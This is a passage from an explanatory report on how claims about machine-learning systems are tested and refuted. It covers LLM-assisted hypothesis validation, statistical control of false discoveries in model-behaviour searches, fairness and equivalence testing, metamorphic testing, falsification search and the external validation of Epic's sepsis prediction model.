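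The error guarantee assumes that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every smaller test is also true. That assumption is doubtful for the second test. Even if ZAP70 has no influence on interleukin-2, the two could be active in the same tissues because immune cells use both. POPPER would then count a real correlation as evidence for regulation. When three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests, they judged that 77% followed strongly enough from the main hypothesis, while the automatic checker passed 85%.

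To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their data to remove any real relationship. With the false-positive limit set at 10%, POPPER wrongly confirmed between 8% and 10% of hypotheses on three benchmarks. It correctly confirmed between 58% and 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check, false confirmations rose to between 13% and 34%. But shuffling also destroys correlations that exist without any regulation, so this experiment can't measure how often POPPER mistakes such a correlation for regulation. The results also depended on the language model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, POPPER wrongly confirmed 78% of the hypotheses on one benchmark.

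POPPER reverses Popper's procedure. To test the hypothesis that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, it derives predictions from the opposite hypothesis and, if those fail, labels the original validated. Popper would have derived predictions from the original hypothesis and given it up if they failed. POPPER's approach is closer to the IDx-DR trial, where the company had to refute the assumption that its device was inadequate.

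### Patterns in the behaviour of generative models

Testers can write as many new test cases as their time and budget allow for a generative model, which produces text or images on request. This makes it easy to find a mistake, but finding the pattern behind it is harder. A single wrong answer about a date is a failure case, while a pattern such as "the model miscounts days across the end of February" is a failure mode, which testers can use to predict further mistakes.

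Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, search for failure modes with questions that have checkable answers. Part of the search, called Macro, proposes questions on topics it hasn't covered, and the other part, Micro, makes small changes to earlier questions. To decide which earlier question *v* to build on next, the program adds its past success to a bonus for neglected branches:

score(*v*) = *p̂*(*v*) + *β* √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*)).

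Here *N*(*v*) is the number of questions built on *v*, *p̂*(*v*) is the share of them that the tested model got wrong, *N*(*u*) is the same count for *u*, the question from which *v* came, and *β* sets the size of the bonus. ProbeLLM then groups the failures by the kind of mistake and gives a language model typical examples from each group to describe. It also supplies failures from the edge of the group, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly, so that the description isn't too broad.

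Such a search provides little evidence of how often a model fails in use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 68% of the questions wrong in a search that started from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the program was steering towards questions that the model would get wrong. A failure mode found this way is also a hypothesis suggested by the data, so testing it requires new questions.

That second step matters a great deal, according to *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English or drawing too many right-handed people. They tried five search methods, from asking the model about itself to sending an "investigator" agent that keeps a research log. All five relied on the searching model's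 judgement of what it had found. The researchers then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries, and estimated that between 40% and 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the method.

The obvious repair is to save half the queries for testing the patterns found with the other half. Madras and colleagues did this with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values, which remains valid when the hypotheses overlap. If the tester allows for *K* hypotheses and will accept a false discovery rate of *α*, the procedure reports the *k* patterns with the largest e-values, for the largest *k* at which each of them is at least

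*K* / (*kα*).

With 30 hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a single pattern needs an e-value of at least 300 to pass, but ten patterns can pass together if each has an e-value of at least 30. Using these thresholds brought the false discovery rate down to around the target. It also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average, because the total number of queries stayed the same.

Part of that burden comes from having to fix *K* in advance. A tester who allows for 30 hypotheses but examines only 12 has set the threshold two and a half times as high as necessary. Lowering it afterwards is generally unsafe because a searcher who watches the results could stop just when a false pattern happens to look convincing. The researchers' new method, DISCO, makes this safe by restricting the searcher. In its basic form, the program that picks the next hypothesis sees only which of a few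 broad ranges each e-value lies in, not the model's outputs. DISCO also permanently stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a ceiling (50 in these experiments) or it has been tested for a set number of rounds (three). These restrictions provably limit how much the search can exploit luck, so DISCO can base the threshold on the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

These are the average numbers of patterns that each method reported, and that later passed a test on new queries:

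| Method | Text: reported | Text: confirmed | Images: reported | Images: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent, then e-value test | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

A method that resembles DISCO but fixes *K* in advance confirmed 4.4 patterns in text and 4.1 in images, so letting *K* vary does seem to help. The correction for multiple testing mattered less here than one might expect. Madras and colleagues also tried reporting any pattern whose e-value passed a fixed threshold, regardless of how many they had tested. This confirmed 7.9 patterns in text and 5.9 in images, and only about 1% of its reports seemed to be false. But it exceeded the target rate of false reports in a simulation where real patterns were rare, as they are for a hospital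 with 800 slices and one bad one.

DISCO's guarantee covers only the patterns it reports, so the search can still miss others. It confirmed about 13 patterns in how a model draws right-handed people but only one in how a model draws mirror images. The researchers suggest that symmetry is an unusual subject and that the model running the search has little useful prior knowledge of it. They also warn that a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompt used in the search.

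### Can language models write a falsifiable test?

SMART, POPPER and DISCO all depend on a language model to propose hypotheses worth testing. In *What Proves You Wrong* (August 2026), Wang, Yuan and colleagues measured a related skill. Their benchmark, Lit2Test, gives a model four recent machine-learning papers on one subject and asks it to propose a follow-up study. The proposal must name a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could test it, the deciding metric, a result that would support the hypothesis and a result that would refute it (the refutation condition).

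Four models each wrote proposals for 200 sets of papers. A fifth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the proposals in pairs with their sources hidden, judging every pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 ranked first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers left 250 of the 1,200 pairs out of the ranking because Gemini's verdict changed with the order or was a tie at least once. Counting those pairs as ties gave the same ranking.

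Falsifiability rarely separated the proposals. Across 90 pairs examined more closely, the judge preferred one proposal on that criterion in only 33 of 180 judgements, and it was the sole deciding criterion once. The judge could recognise obvious defects in a refutation condition. It always preferred the original when the researchers inserted one, but was less consistent when the defect was subtle. All four models seem to have usually been able to give a result that would count against their hypothesis. Their proposals differed more in whether the experiment was small enough to carry out and whether the metric could settle the question.

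In one comparison, two proposals had nearly the same hypothesis about why a method works. The first would have measured an overall score that could improve for many reasons, while the second would have measured a quantity that depended on the proposed mechanism. The judge and most of the human raters preferred the second. Either test could have given a negative result, but a false hypothesis might well have passed the first one, so that test was not severe by Mayo's standard.

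The evidence from people is limited. Three computer science undergraduates rated 90 pairs and agreed with one another only modestly (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The judge matched the students' majority in 34 of the 39 cases where the judge had been consistent and the students had a clear majority. Wang and colleagues did not run any of the 800 proposed experiments, so the ranking reflects how good the tests seem from their descriptions.

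## How can a claim of fairness be put at risk?

From late 2018 until early 2024, IntelliVision advertised its face-recognition software as having "Zero gender or racial bias". Its parent company built the software into products such as a home security system that lets people in when it recognises their faces. IntelliVision had also sent its algorithms to NIST, the US standards agency, for testing. According to the FTC's *Complaint* of December 2024, NIST's published error rates for the algorithms differed by sex and by region of birth, and the company had no testing to support its claim.

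If "bias" means a difference in error rates, any difference contradicts a claim of "zero bias". But IntelliVision never defined the word. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) lists other possible meanings, such as the developers' intentions or how carefully they tried to avoid disparities. NIST's figures would not refute a claim about intentions. Ferguson declined to choose a definition. He argued that because the company had left the word undefined, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

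IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made its order final in January 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires the company, like Workado with its AI-text detector, to have reliable evidence before it calls its software accurate or unbiased. IntelliVision must also keep any evidence that contradicts its test results. In August 2026 the FTC announced that it would stop bringing cases based on disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes without evidence of intent. The case against IntelliVision was about unsupported advertising claims, so the new policy does not remove its legal basis.

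### What a fairness claim has to specify

A test can refute a claim of fairness only if the claim names the groups, the type of error, the largest gap between groups that the claimant will tolerate, and the population.

The type of error matters because a face lock can fail by rejecting a resident or by admitting a stranger. NIST found that many algorithms wrongly match women more often than men, and West African, East African and East Asian faces more often than Eastern European ones. A lock could reject male and female residents equally often and still admit more strangers when the resident is a woman. The population matters because a gap that is absent in well-lit passport photographs may appear in images taken on a dark porch.

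A claimant needs to state a tolerated gap because exact equality is almost never true of a real system. This margin should depend on how much harm a gap would do. The mole company might decide on five percentage points and promise:

> Among adults who consult a family doctor about a mole, version 3.1 misses melanomas at most 5 percentage points more often in patients with dark skin than in patients with light skin.

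It would also have to say how a nurse decides whose skin counts as dark.

### "No significant difference" is not equality

Suppose thousands of earlier cases have shown that the classifier misses 10% of melanomas in light-skinned patients. The hospital has only 30 melanomas from dark-skinned patients, and the classifier misses 6 of them, or 20%. If its true miss rate for these patients were also 10%, it would miss 6 or more about 7% of the time. The difference is therefore not significant at the 5% level, and the company announces "no significant difference between skin tones".

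This result is poor evidence of equality. The difference would have been significant at 7 misses, but a classifier that truly misses 20% of these melanomas would miss that many only 39% of the time. The result is compatible with a true miss rate from about 8% to 39%.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the stated margin, so the burden of proof is on the claimant, as it was in the IDx-DR trial. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, take the method from drug regulation and allow three verdicts. A model passes if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

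For the mole classifier, a gap of five points means a miss rate of 15% in dark-skinned patients. Here are the verdicts when the risk of wrongly passing or failing the classifier is at most 5% each:

| | 30 melanomas | 300 melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| Misses that earn a pass | 0 or 1 | 34 or fewer |
| Misses that leave the question open | 2 to 8 | 35 to 55 |
| Misses that mean failure | 9 or more | 56 or more |
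| Chance of a pass if there is no gap | 18% | 81% |
| Chance of failure if the gap is 10 points | 13% | 74% |

The company's 6 misses in 30 leave the question open. The table also covers only a gap that harms dark-skinned patients. A full equivalence test must also rule out a five-point gap in the other direction, which requires at least 5 misses in 30. Ruling out the first gap requires at most 1 miss, so no result on 30 melanomas could pass the full test.

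Finding 300 melanomas in dark-skinned patients is hard. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the number of people with the disease in the smaller group, not the group's total size, limits a comparison of miss rates. If 20 in every 1,000 patients have a melanoma, the hospital needs about 15,000 dark-skinned patients, and in practice more, because melanoma is rarer in dark skin.

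Some groups are too small for any test of outcomes. If a program rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group about 6% of the time by chance, so even this worst case would not be significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this kind of limit for groups of different sizes. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated the same gap in groups of different sizes and detected it in about 9% of runs with 5 members and 95% with 120. It recommends treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved and looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

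An equivalence test suits a company that wants to advertise fairness, but a regulator who wants to accuse a company may need the opposite presumption. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, presume that the gap is tolerable and certify a violation only if the data refute that. They also offer a more sensitive early-warning test that allows more false alarms near the margin.

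Huang and Hooker applied their three verdicts to the prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for one standard driver, and all 34 failed. Drivers in mostly non-white postal areas paid between $34 and $158 a year more than drivers in white areas of comparable risk. This result depends heavily on how risk is measured, and the industry had disputed an earlier analysis of the same data, arguing that its measure of risk was a poor stand-in for each insurer's own. Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration of the method rather than a finding about any particular insurer.

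When a gap is close to the tolerance, a pass-or-fail verdict can depend on technical details. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran a language model that classified people by employment status and compared the shares of men and women it selected. With precise arithmetic, the gap was 5.7 percentage points, and the model failed an audit with a 5-point tolerance. In a compressed format that rounds numbers more coarsely, the gap was 4.2 points, and the model passed. Whenever the format changed the verdict, the margin of error included the tolerance, so a rule with three verdicts would have left the case open.

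### Criteria that exclude one another

Even a precise fairness claim covers only one kind of fairness. Suppose the mole classifier catches 90% of melanomas and clears 80% of benign moles in both groups, so its error rates are equal. The chance that a flagged patient has a melanoma is

*πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *c*)],

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* is the specificity and *π* is the base rate, the share of patients who have a melanoma. If *π* is 20 in 1,000 for light-skinned patients and 2 in 1,000 for dark-skinned ones, a flag is right 8.4% of the time in the first group and 0.9% in the second. A dark-skinned patient could reasonably complain that a flag is almost always a false alarm.

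The company could make flags equally reliable by raising the specificity for dark-skinned patients to 98%, but then the error rates would differ. When base rates differ, several common fairness criteria can't all hold unless the classifier makes no errors. Refuting "flags are equally reliable" therefore doesn't refute "error rates are equal", and a company that promises only "fairness" can say it meant the other claim when a test refutes one.

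### Does the model predict the wrong thing?

A comparison of error rates does not test whether the labels measure what the developer wants to predict. If they measure it poorly, a model can have equal error rates across groups and still predict the wrong thing. Coston cites a healthcare algorithm that used patients' past costs as a measure of their medical needs and underestimated the needs of Black patients.

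This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a prediction captures what it is said to capture. Coston tests one part of it, discriminant validity, which requires a model to predict the outcomes it should predict better than those it should not. In law school admissions, the real target is how well an applicant would do, which nobody can measure directly. The tester therefore chooses permissible outcomes, such as grades and passing the bar exam, and an impermissible one, such as race. The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one.

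The test takes a fixed model that gives each person a score and proceeds as follows:

1. Using data set aside for the purpose, the tester converts the score into a probability for each outcome separately. The formula is 1 / (1 + exp(*A* × score + *B*)), with *A* and *B* fitted anew for each outcome. This step, called Platt scaling, means that a score built to predict grades also gets its best chance to predict race.
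2. On new data, the tester calculates a loss for each person and outcome. The usual choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened. A probability of 80% costs 0.22 and one of 20% costs 1.61.
3. With one permissible outcome, the tester subtracts its loss from the impermissible outcome's loss for each person, and uses a standard test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) to check whether the differences tend to be above zero.
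4. With several permissible outcomes, the tester ranks all the losses for each person, with 1 for the best-predicted outcome, and averages the ranks of the impermissible one. With three permissible outcomes, the average would be 2.5 if the losses were interchangeable. The tester shuffles the losses within each person many times to see how often chance alone produces an average as high as the real one.

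If the data refute the null hypothesis, the model passes. If they don't, the verdict is inconclusive.

### Law school grades, race and gender

Coston tried this with data on American law students, using their admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year law school grades would be above the median. The first of three models was an ordinary logistic regression. The other two used adversarial training, in which a second program tries to recover a sensitive characteristic from the model's internal data and the model learns to prevent it. One was trained to hide race and the other gender.

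The logistic regression passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 46% of students and the best-predicted for only 2%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. Of the two models trained to hide one of these attributes, the one for gender passed its test and the one for race did not. These results account for there being four tests.

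A simpler check would have been to correlate each model's scores with each outcome. The table compares the correlations with the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it (0.5 is guessing):

| Outcome | Logistic regression: correlation | AUC | Trained to hide race: correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
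| Overall grades | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.49 |

Of the four correlations for the model trained to hide race, only the one with gender is lower than the one with race, which suggests that the training worked. Coston objects that correlations use raw scores, don't define what counts as failure, and don't control error rates. An uneven split between groups also keeps correlations low, and about 93% of the students in the data were white. By AUC, which doesn't depend on the split, this model still predicted race better than it predicted first-year grades.

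Coston's test seems to have the opposite weakness. If a model's scores were random, Platt scaling would give every student a 93% probability of being white, and the loss would be only 0.07 for the 93% who are. For an evenly split outcome, such as above-median grades, the loss would be 0.69 for everyone. Race would therefore be the best-predicted outcome for roughly 93% of students, even though the scores contained no information about it. The logistic regression's 91% is no higher than that. Coston intends the calibration to remove the effects of different base rates, but uneven outcomes can still look easy to predict after it.

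A result in the paper's appendix also supports this reading. The logistic regression was only slightly better than chance at predicting which students came from the richest families (its AUC was 0.54), yet it did not pass the test for family income either. For 92% of students, its loss was lower when predicting income than when predicting grades, and about 92% of students were outside the richest category.

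The same weakness can help a model pass. Most students pass the bar exam, so even random scores would usually predict that outcome well and rank it first. Gender and the two kinds of grades would then mostly share the second, third and fourth places, which average 3, above the 2.5 expected by chance. A model with random scores might therefore pass for gender. The AUC of 0.50 and a simpler version of the test, which compared gender with grades alone, better support the conclusion about gender.

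The AUC also justifies the worry about the logistic regression, which predicted race much better than it predicted any measure of success. The evidence is mixed for the model trained to hide race. One possible fix is to measure how far each loss falls below the loss from always guessing the base rate.

### Re-arrest, age and race

Coston's other study concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. Such a tool can reasonably consider age, but the study tested whether the scores do more than pick out young defendants.

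The test for age gave a p-value close to 1, so COMPAS did not pass. The uneven split may again be part of the reason, since only a third of the tenth of defendants with the highest scores were under 25. By AUC, COMPAS predicted re-arrest (0.70) slightly better than it predicted age (0.69) or race (0.68).

The p-value for race was 0.0255. This would have passed as a single test at the 5% level, but with two tests the threshold was 0.025, so the result was inconclusive. The difference of 0.0005 is too small to mean much.

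A clear pass would not have been reassuring either. Police don't detect every crime, and they arrest members of some groups more often for the same behaviour. Even if COMPAS had predicted re-arrest much better than it predicted race, it might have been predicting police activity rather than crime. Coston's test can't detect this, because it assumes that the permissible outcomes reflect the real target better than the impermissible one does. The data also left out defendants whom the courts had kept in jail, although COMPAS is meant for them too.

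Coston does not offer the method as a test of fairness, and a model can pass it despite large gaps in error rates between groups. A mole classifier could predict melanoma far better than it predicts skin tone and still miss twice as many melanomas in dark-skinned patients. The test also covers only the impermissible outcomes that someone thought to include.

### "The same decision had this person been of another group"

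Some fairness claims are about individuals. A model is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Roy and colleagues note that this depends on the true causal relationships between group membership and everything else in a person's records, which are rarely known in medicine.

Nobody can observe the same person in both groups. An auditor can change the "group" entry in someone's file and rerun the model. If the decision changes, the model evidently uses that entry. But the person's schooling, address and test results might also have been different in another group, and changing the one entry does not change them.

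Suppose a college admits applicants purely on a test score. Applicants who grew up speaking a minority language score lower on average, but within any one school district the two language groups score the same. Two causal stories fit:

- language → district → test score
- language ← district → test score

In the first story, landlords steer minority-language families into districts with bad schools. If an applicant from one of these families had been born into a majority-language family, they might well have grown up in a better district, scored higher and been admitted, so the admissions rule is not counterfactually fair. In the second story, the district where children grow up determines both the language they speak and the quality of their school. If an applicant had spoken a different language, their district and score would have been the same, so the rule is counterfactually fair.

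Both stories predict the same statistical pattern, so no number of applicants' files can show which is true. The college can still make part of its claim refutable by publishing the causal story it relies on. If the two language groups scored differently within the same district, that would count against both stories. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the files, such as records of how families came to live where they do.

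## How are claims about robustness and changed conditions tested?

A model is robust if it keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change. "The mole classifier is robust" is as vague as "the classifier performs well" until the company specifies the changes and what counts as working. The evidence needed to refute the claim depends on those details. If the claim is that turning a photograph upside down never changes the label, one photograph whose label changes is enough to refute it. Refuting "the classifier also catches at least 90% of melanomas at Brazilian clinics" requires a sample of patients from those clinics. Claims about what would happen if doctors treated people differently are harder to test, because nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments.

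### Pairs of inputs

Checking whether a classifier has labelled a mole correctly means paying for a laboratory diagnosis. Metamorphic testing can find errors without one. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether the two outputs are consistent with that effect. For example, turning a photograph of a mole upside down doesn't change whether the mole is malignant, so the classifier should give both versions the same label. If the labels differ, one of them is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which.

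Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, present a language called NOMOS for writing such requirements, and software that turns each requirement into thousands of tests. One requirement is for models that rate a criminal's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high:

risk(*x*) ≤ risk(*x*′) whenever *x*′ differs from *x* only in listing more felonies.

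The software takes a real record, adds between 1 and 10 felonies (up to a total of 20), and runs the model on both versions. Suppose the record describes a 30-year-old man with two felonies, and the model rates his risk "high". If it rates him "medium" when the record shows five felonies, the pair refutes the claim that the model meets the requirement, even if the tester doesn't know whether he reoffended.

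Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 requirements for models that handle records, images, speech, hotel reviews and simple games. They ran 5,000 tests per requirement, repeated this ten times, and found violations of 26 of them. A neural network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending broke a rule about felonies about 43 times in 5,000 tests, and a similar rule about misdemeanours about 620 times. A decision tree trained on the same data was slightly less accurate, but it broke the first rule only three or four times and the second never. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model meets such requirements.

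Five of the six requirements that survived are less well supported than their survival suggests. Four concerned features that almost never affected the models' answers, and a model that ignores a feature can't respond to it in the wrong direction. The fifth was the felony rule in reverse, that removing felonies should never raise the risk. Over all possible records, this is the same requirement as the original rule, because any pair of records that breaks one also breaks the other when taken in the opposite order. The software found violations when it added felonies but none in 5,000 tests when it removed them, presumably because few real records list many felonies to remove. The reversed rule therefore survived even though the other set of tests had already produced counterexamples to it.

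Metamorphic testing is harder with language models, because it is difficult to reword a text without changing the right answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and tried 36 of them on three models, in about 560,000 tests. In one test, GPT-4 had to judge whether a sentence implied that a man was performing. It correctly answered that the sentence left this open, but after a paraphrase it answered that the sentence did imply it.

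On average, the models violated the relation in 18% of tests. Cho and colleagues checked 967 of the violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. For example, a program that was supposed to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a human reader might not understand either. In other cases, the software that compared the answers treated two replies as different when both meant "unknown". A violation refutes the claim of consistency only if the tester has changed the input and compared the answers correctly.

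Some violations were also hard to reproduce. When Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests nine more times, 28% failed in all ten runs, but more than a third failed in five or fewer. A tester should therefore report how often a pair fails, in keeping with Popper's demand for a reproducible effect.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. In about 37% of the tests, the model's original answer disagreed with the dataset's label, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the relation still held. A program that labelled every mole "benign" would pass the upside-down test every time. The three language models are several generations old, so their failure rates are out of date, but the false alarms came largely from the method and could occur with newer models.

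### Searching for a counterexample

Engineers use a search called falsification to test claims that a system will meet a requirement under every condition in a stated range. They define a safety margin, a number that is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. A program then varies the conditions to make the margin as small as possible.

Suppose a carmaker claims that its automatic brakes will stop a car before it hits an obstacle 100 metres ahead. The claim covers speeds up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and roads on which the car can brake at 5 to 8 metres per second squared. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the margin in metres is

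100 − 0.5*v* − *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. The second term is the distance the car travels before the brakes respond, and the third is the braking distance. A search might go like this:

| Run | Speed (m/s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 65 |
| 2 | 25 | 8 | 48 |
| 3 | 25 | 6 | 35 |
| 4 | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 5 | −5 |

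The fifth run ends in a collision, which refutes the claim. An ordinary test would count the first four runs as passes, but the search uses their shrinking margin to set its direction. About 1 in 800 of the permitted combinations leads to a collision, so 100 random tests would have an 88% chance of finding none.

Suppose the carmaker now restricts its claim to roads that allow a deceleration of at least 6. The search will find no failures, and a formal proof can show that the formula allows none. At any permitted speed, the car travels at most 15 metres before the brakes respond and at most 75 metres while braking, so the margin is always at least 10 metres. The proof covers infinitely many combinations, including those that nobody tried. But it applies only to the formula, so the real car can still hit the obstacle if, for example, worn brakes take a full second to respond.

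A search that finds no violation is weaker evidence than a proof, especially when part of the system is learned. Suppose a neural network that decides when to brake takes an extra second to recognise an obstacle when the sun is within a narrow band of angles. At 30 metres per second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the margin is −20 metres inside the band and 10 metres everywhere else. Because the margin doesn't shrink as the sun approaches the band, it can't guide the search there. If the band covers a thousandth of the possible angles, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it.

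The rule of three gives an upper limit on a system's failure rate after a run of random trials with no failures. It can't show that no failure exists, and it doesn't apply when a search chooses the cases. As with red-teaming, a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of robustness unless it would probably have found one if it existed. Testers can check this by planting faults and counting how many the search finds. Claims that a defence makes a model robust have often failed under stronger tests than the developer ran.

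Researchers can also prove properties of neural networks, for example by calculating the range of values that each layer can produce. But these calculations can lose information about how quantities are related. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, a method that treats the two terms of *x* − *x* as unrelated puts the result between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Over many layers, the calculated range may grow until it includes failures that the network could never produce, which leaves the tester with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

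*Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents LAZ, an extension of NOMOS that uses small proofs about ranges to speed up a search. One requirement it tests is that a learned controller for landing a simulated spacecraft should win at least as many games when the starting position is made easier. The controller plays ten games from the original position and ten from the easier one, where the ground is lower and the controller has more time.

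Suppose that after 15 games it has won six of the harder games and two of the easier ones, with two harder and three easier games left. It will finish with 6 to 8 wins in the harder games and 2 to 5 in the easier ones, so it is certain to break the requirement. LAZ detects this and skips the last five games. LAZ found as many violations as NOMOS, with a median increase of 33% in tests per second. Each of these proofs settles the result only for the starting position tested.

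The controller broke this requirement in about 125 of 5,000 tests by Christakis and colleagues. When they instead raised the ground to make the game harder, the controller won more often than before in about 3,330 of 5,000 tests. The starting positions came from a two-hour automatic search, so these figures don't estimate how often the controller would fail in normal play. A violation means only that the controller did worse with an advantage than without one, not that it usually crashes. Christakis and colleagues also trained the controller ten times with such positions mixed in and ten times without. The best version from the mixed training had fewer violations in eight of the ten comparisons and the same number in the other two.

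### The same model at another hospital

Other claims are about a model's average performance at a new site. The best-known example concerns a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which released the first version of the model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

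*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset to when clinicians acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to official ones and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that didn't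 matter clinically. The Michigan result therefore counts strongly against the claim that the model gives doctors useful early warning, but it doesn't refute the figure Epic got using its own definition.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

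In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
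|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert level that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUCs roughly matched Epic's figures. But Epic's range only describes the three sites where Epic had tested the model. A claim such as "the AUC will be at least 0.80 at any hospital that adjusts the model to its own records" could have failed at any of the four new sites, though it would have passed at all of them.

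A claim about an alert level would not have held across hospitals. At Emory's level of 37, the Michigan hospital would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis before the model could produce a usable score, because its scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Counting those patients as missed would lower the share caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

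The figures also depend on what the researchers count. The AUC of 0.82 at Michigan comes from counting each hospital visit as one case. When researchers instead count each score separately and check whether sepsis follows within four hours, the AUC falls to 0.75. Staff there would have to check about 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis that follows within four hours.

The alerts may also have affected the measured accuracy. The researchers counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

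Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version silently, so that no clinician saw its scores. They compared three common definitions of sepsis across 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system:

| | Hospital quality reporting (SEP-1) | Clinical research (Sepsis-3) | Public health surveillance (ASE) |
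|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for all visits | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| AUC for patients admitted through the emergency department | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The choice of patients made at least as much difference as the definition of sepsis. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. Low scores for these people can raise a model's AUC, even if the model is much worse at finding sepsis among patients ill enough to stay. A hospital that wants the model for its wards should therefore test a claim about admitted patients.

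### Rare cases that matter

All these results are averages over the patients who happened to arrive. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, argue that even typical test cases are not enough, because an average gives every case and every error the same weight. If a self-driving car misclassifies a pedestrian, that error counts the same as misclassifying a can on the road.

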